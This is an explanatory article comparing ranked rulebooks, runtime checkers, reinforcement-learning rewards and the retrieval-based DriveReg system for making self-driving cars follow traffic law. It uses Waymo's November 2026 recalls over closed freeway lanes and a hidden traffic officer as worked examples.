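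Whether a car may legally cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle depends on the place. If the traffic code allows it, the exception belongs in the checker's formula, and the strict version was incomplete. If the code has no such exception, crossing is a violation that many people would consider justified, and someone has to decide whether to allow it. The car-technology company Aptiv argues that driverless cars must break some rules to put safety first, for example when a double-parked truck forces a detour across solid lane markings.

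### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method, developed at Aptiv's self-driving company nuTonomy, for ranking rules. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and increases with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For a collision with a person, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to the body.

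A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Plan $x$ is at least as good as plan $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules form a single list from most to least important, the program compares two plans on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

With the van, the scores could look like this:

| Plan | 1. Oncoming traffic (seconds short of a safe gap) | 2. Blockage (1 if the car stays stuck) | 3. Solid line (seconds across it) |
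|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out now | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait for a gap, then pass | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Pulling out now comes last because it is the only plan that breaks the top rule. Waiting for a gap comes first because it does better than staying behind the van on the second rule, even though it keeps the car across the line longest. If the solid-line rule ranked above the blockage rule, staying behind the van would come first, as it does with the strict checker.

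The ranking doesn't define what counts as a blockage. If every stationary vehicle ahead counted, the best plan at a red light would be to overtake the queue. Much of the difficulty of handling the exception therefore lies in defining a blockage.

A rulebook, as Censi and colleagues define it, ranks plans without forbidding any, so a car can still choose the least bad option when every option breaks a rule. Developers can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In their example of a blocked lane, the car squeezes past the obstacle inside its lane if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses the lane boundary to keep a proper distance if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues write that, ideally, national regulations based on public debate would set the priorities between conflicting rules, and developers would resolve what remained.

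Some of these choices are hard to defend in some cases. One of the paper's rulebooks treats collisions that are the car's fault as worse than collisions that others cause. A car that can't avoid a crash then hits an obstacle in its lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, which seems reasonable. Taken literally, though, the same order makes a fatal crash caused by someone else preferable to a light scrape caused by the car.

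### The same ranking in a checker and in a reward

A runtime checker can use a rulebook to compare the policy's proposal with the fallback, and accept the proposal unless the fallback ranks higher. When the car is behind the van, the fallback is to stay put. The checker rejects "pull out now", which ranks below staying, and accepts "wait for a gap, then pass", which ranks above it. Stopping halfway past the van would leave the car facing oncoming traffic, so before the car pulls out, the checker also needs a safe way for it to finish passing or drop back.

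Ranking the rules weakens the guarantee. A strict checker with correct inputs never accepts a plan that breaks a written rule, while a checker that ranks the rules guarantees only that no accepted plan is worse than the fallback. A developer can still treat the top rule as absolute and rank only the others.

Reinforcement learning normally needs a single number as its reward, and the obvious way to get one is a weighted sum. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the three plans cost

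$$\text{stay: } 10 \qquad \text{pull out now: } 150 + 4 = 154 \qquad \text{wait for a gap: } 6$$

which gives the same order as the rulebook. But the weights reproduce the ranking only for these particular scores. If there are two vans and passing them takes 12 seconds, waiting for a gap costs 12 and the car stays put. If pulling out now leaves the car only 0.01 seconds short of a safe gap, it costs $1 + 4 = 5$, less than the 6 for waiting. The car would then accept a slightly unsafe gap to spend two seconds less across the line.

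Larger weights help, but they become extreme. Suppose a car can spend up to 60 seconds across the line, and the program measures gaps in steps of 0.01 seconds. The blockage then needs a weight above 60, say 61, and the gap needs one above

$$\frac{61 + 60}{0.01} = 12{,}100$$

If the gap can take any value, no finite weight is enough. Very large penalties also make the return noisy, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described for rare accidents. Censi and colleagues allow a weighted sum only between rules of equal rank.

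In *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Qin (2023) trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator with a rulebook as part of the reward, so that it would briefly break a low-ranked rule when a more important one required it. The policy learned faster and ended up performing better than versions without the rulebook. Qin says the method is limited when there are more rules or higher speeds, and suggests automating the choice of reward coefficients.

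A developer could avoid weighting the rules by rewarding each action according to its rank. Dagda and colleagues' training compares four actions for each image, and the program could give the most points to whichever action the rulebook ranks first. Training would still average those points over many scenes, so gains in common scenes could outweigh a danger in a rare one.

Under strict ranking, a good plan can rank below waiting behind the van forever if the car misjudges the gap by 0.01 seconds. The usual remedy would be to count shortfalls below, say, 0.1 seconds as zero, but that adds another threshold to choose.

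### Exceptions that nobody has listed

The case for learning is that exceptions depend on more context than anyone can write down. Before passing the van, a good driver may notice whether its hazard lights are on, whether someone is unloading it, whether the vehicles in front of it are moving and whether its driver is about to pull away. A formula can cover all 1,024 combinations of ten such yes-or-no facts without a separate line for each, but its author has to know which facts matter. A network can learn which ones matter from how thousands of drivers dealt with stopped vehicles, provided its inputs contain the relevant details.

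In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes "traffic breaks" on California's freeways, in which a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. He had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A Waymo tried to get past. He argues that driving is a social behaviour as well as a matter of rules, since people wave each other through and improvise an order when traffic lights fail. He also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if a police detour leads onto a highway where the car isn't allowed.

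These examples show that exceptions are hard to list in advance, but not that a network would learn them. Waymo's car tried to pass even though its driving model is learned.

An advantage of written rules is that people can inspect an exception before cars use it on the road. If a formula allows the car to cross a solid line whenever the vehicle ahead has its hazard lights on, a reviewer can object that drivers at the end of a traffic jam also use them. A policy trained on recordings in which every passed vehicle had its hazard lights on may learn the same bad exception, but reviewers couldn't find it by reading the code. Testers would have to think to test a traffic jam. Gerstenecker and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind when their planner swerved for cones beside the road.

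A written exception can also start to apply in new situations when other parts of the software change. According to NHTSA's filing on the school bus recall, Waymo's cars had long had features to avoid impeding priority vehicles, but these began to override staying stopped only after Waymo changed how the software predicts what others will do. A review of the exception alone would have found no change. It is unclear from the filing whether those features were written or learned.

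As a compromise, Censi and colleagues suggest using local driving data to learn values in a rulebook, such as the minimum distance from an obstacle, while ranking fixed safety rules above them. They claim that even deliberately misleading data could then never undermine safety, but this is true only to the extent that the top-ranked rules are correct and cover the danger in question.

### Waymo's two recalls of November 2026

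On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the US road-safety regulator, one about closed freeway lanes and one about junctions where people direct traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filings on the car-news site AutoSpies, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488 and reports that each recall appears to cover the whole driverless fleet.

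#### Closed lanes

In unusual circumstances, a Waymo could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. AutoSpies counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It had no remedy when it filed the recall, but its cars had already stopped using freeways after an order from California. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the state also cited an attempt to get around a traffic break.

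Waymo had recalled cars in June for a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents in April and May in which cars entered freeway construction zones. In seven of them, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked the closure. According to the filing, the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The remedy improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected a possible one. Every affected car had the remedy by 29 June, but closed-lane incidents were occurring again by October. Waymo has not said publicly whether these had the same causes.

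A rulebook lets developers see when a rule has the wrong priority. If "avoid other hazards" ranks above "stay out of construction zones", the car will enter a construction zone to avoid even a minor hazard. Swapping the two rules would stop the car from entering an empty work area even to avoid a serious crash. The developer would have to split the hazard rule, ranking serious hazards above the construction-zone rule and minor ones below it.

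A written rule also needs to cover a car that is already in the closed lane. If the violation score is 1 for being there at all, every available plan scores 1, so the score doesn't favour leaving. If the score is the distance driven in the lane, the plan that safely leaves soonest scores best. However the rule is written, it doesn't help if the car doesn't recognise the closure.

A training set would need closures with many arrangements of cones, signs and barriers, including some with gaps between cones wide enough to drive through. It would also need examples of vehicles leaving a closed lane. Ordinary recordings contain few of these because most drivers never enter a closed lane, so a developer would probably have to simulate them.

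#### The hidden officer

The second recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' summary, police officers were directing traffic at a junction. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a report that Waymo sent to the regulator, probably describes the same crash, though the published version doesn't show the exact day. The crash it describes happened in Austin in May, after the other car entered the junction on an officer's instruction. The listed speed was 8 mph (13 km/h), nobody reported an injury, and both cars had to be towed.

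The obvious way to write the rule is

$$G(\text{officer signals stop} \Rightarrow \text{standing})$$

This requires the car to stand only while its inputs contain the signal. Once a passing vehicle hides the officer, the condition is false and the car may go. A better version makes the instruction last:

$$G\big(\text{officer signals stop} \Rightarrow (\text{standing}\ W\ \text{officer signals go})\big)$$

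The operator $W$ means that the first fact stays true until the second becomes true, or forever if the second never does. Since the Waymo had responded to the signal, a correctly working checker using this formula would have kept the car in place.

The formula would also keep the car there if the officer switched the traffic lights back on and left. So someone has to decide what else ends the instruction, such as a signal from another officer or a set period with no officer at the junction. The car must also recognise who has authority to direct traffic and which vehicle a gesture is meant for.

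A learned policy needs enough memory to follow an officer directing traffic who is briefly hidden from view. If its input covers the last 2 seconds and the officer has been hidden for 3, the scene looks like an ordinary clear junction, and the network cannot learn to tell the two apart however much data it is trained on. A longer history fixes this but can encourage shortcuts, such as continuing the car's past motion.

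The training set then needs scenes in which the officer disappears from view after signalling. Suppose officers direct traffic at one in 10,000 junction crossings, and something hides the officer after a stop signal in one in 50 of those. Collecting 1,000 examples would take 500 million crossings. Simulation could produce them much faster, for example by driving a bus between the car and the officer, but a developer has to think of each such scenario first. Reinforcement learning would also need a penalty for setting off too early, and defining "too early" requires much the same rule as the formula.

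Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Those six months include testing and talks with the regulator, so they don't show how long the change itself took.

### When the law changes or the car crosses a border

Suppose a city lowers the limit on its main streets from 50 to 30 km/h. A developer who uses a runtime checker updates the limits in the map without changing the formula, and the checker applies them from the next proposal on. The robustness of the earlier plan, with speeds of 46, 49 and 52 km/h, falls from −2 to −22.

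A policy that learned its speeds only from recordings needs new recordings made after the speed limit changes. If most recordings still show cars at 50 and nothing in the input reveals the limit, the policy will copy the majority, as it does with rolling stops. The developer therefore has to remove the old recordings of those streets or give them much less weight, then retrain the policy and test it again.

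The difference is smaller if the policy receives the limit as an input, as ChauffeurNet did. A policy that learned to drive at 30 on other streets with that limit may do so here without retraining. A Gigaflow policy receives the penalty for running red lights as an input, so it can put more weight on them if the developer raises that penalty. But this works only for quantities that the developer anticipated. A new duty, such as giving way to buses that pull out, requires a new formula for the checker, and new recordings or a new reward for the policy. Either the checker or the policy may also need a new ability to detect a bus's turn signal.

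A developer who uses both approaches can edit the checker on the day the law changes and retrain the policy later. Until then, the policy would keep proposing 50 on streets where the limit is now 30, and the checker would have to intervene on all of them.

To handle differences between countries, Censi and colleagues propose that developers add local rules to a base rulebook of rules that apply everywhere. They warn that a new rule can change how the rulebook ranks the car's possible plans, and they guarantee that the old rankings hold only if the new rule has the lowest priority. Most laws need a higher priority, because if a ban on turning right at a red light ranked below the length of the route, for example, the car would take it into account only when choosing between equally long plans. The developer has to place the ban higher and then check which earlier decisions have changed.

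Aptiv claims that ranked rules let a car adapt from country to country without rewriting or retraining its decision-making system. This is plausible for the program that compares plans, but the car must still recognise local signs and predict local drivers. In Patrikar and colleagues' Boston tests, the rule-based planner performed badly because of poor predictions.

### DriveReg and looking up the law

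Instead of editing formulas or retraining a policy, a developer can give a language model the text of the local law. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, built a system called DriveReg that does this in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the camera images and writes a search query about the situation.
2. A search program finds the most similar paragraphs in the local documents, then the most relevant sentences within them.
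3. A language model, GPT-4o, decides which of these rules apply. It labels each possible action, such as accelerating or changing lanes, as lawful or unlawful and as safe or unsafe, and cites the rules it used.
4. The system keeps only the actions that are both lawful and safe.

For Boston, the documents include state law, city regulations, the official driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten driving norms. When a law changes, the developer replaces a document instead of retraining a network. The developer has to delete the old text, because a similarity search could otherwise return both versions.

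The researchers tested DriveReg on 500 scenarios from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. They wrote 360 of these as text, including 60 hard ones that involve local peculiarities or at least three rules at once, such as a school bus at a junction with broken signals. The other 140 came from real drives. These are the percentages of actions that received the correct label in the written scenarios:

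| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieved rules | DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, normal scenarios | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| Lawfulness, hard scenarios | 86 | 95 | 99 |
| Safety, normal scenarios | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| Safety, hard scenarios | 88 | 90 | 94 |

Retrieved rules improved the five tested language models' accuracy on lawfulness by 1 to 5 points in normal scenarios and 7 to 12 points in hard ones. The models often missed local laws such as Boston's requirement to stay in the right lane except to pass or prepare for a left turn. In the real scenes, accuracy on lawfulness rose from 86% with GPT-4o alone to 94% with DriveReg in Boston, from 91% to 95% in Los Angeles and from 84% to 91% in Singapore.

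One of the real scenes shows why the local text matters. DriveReg correctly labels a planned right turn at a red light in Singapore as unlawful. Many places in the United States allow a right turn on red, but people in Singapore drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic. A model that applied the American rule in Singapore would approve a dangerous manoeuvre.

Retrieval has some of the same weaknesses as a runtime checker. It can't apply a law that is missing from its documents, and the test hardly covers this because the researchers designed the written scenarios around those documents. It also depends on perception. The written scenarios describe the scene correctly, but in the real ones the system sometimes mistook solid lane markings for broken ones. If it made this mistake behind the broken-down van, it would look up the wrong rule.

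Like a learned policy, DriveReg uses a network to apply the rules, so the evidence for it is statistical. Even at 95% accuracy, it mislabels one action in 20, and the overall figure doesn't separate unlawful actions it allowed from lawful ones it rejected. Its search found every relevant rule in all 20 hard Boston scenarios, while three other search methods did so in 10 to 12, but 20 scenarios are too few to rule out occasional misses. The cited rules make a decision easier to review than a bare steering command, but the model can cite the right rule and still apply it wrongly.

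DriveReg also doesn't rank rules by priority. If the documents contain an exception for stationary vehicles, the system may find it and let the car pass the van. If they don't, and waiting is the only lawful action, the car waits as it would with a strict checker. In an emergency where every action breaks some rule, the system rejects every action and has no way to choose the least bad one.

In road tests in Los Angeles, a human drove while DriveReg ran in parallel, so its decisions never affected the car. It took about 2 seconds per decision with a written explanation and about 1 second without. Cai and colleagues consider the shorter time suitable for most high-level decisions. DriveReg could help decide whether to pass the van, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres a second, so a much faster checker would have to monitor oncoming traffic.
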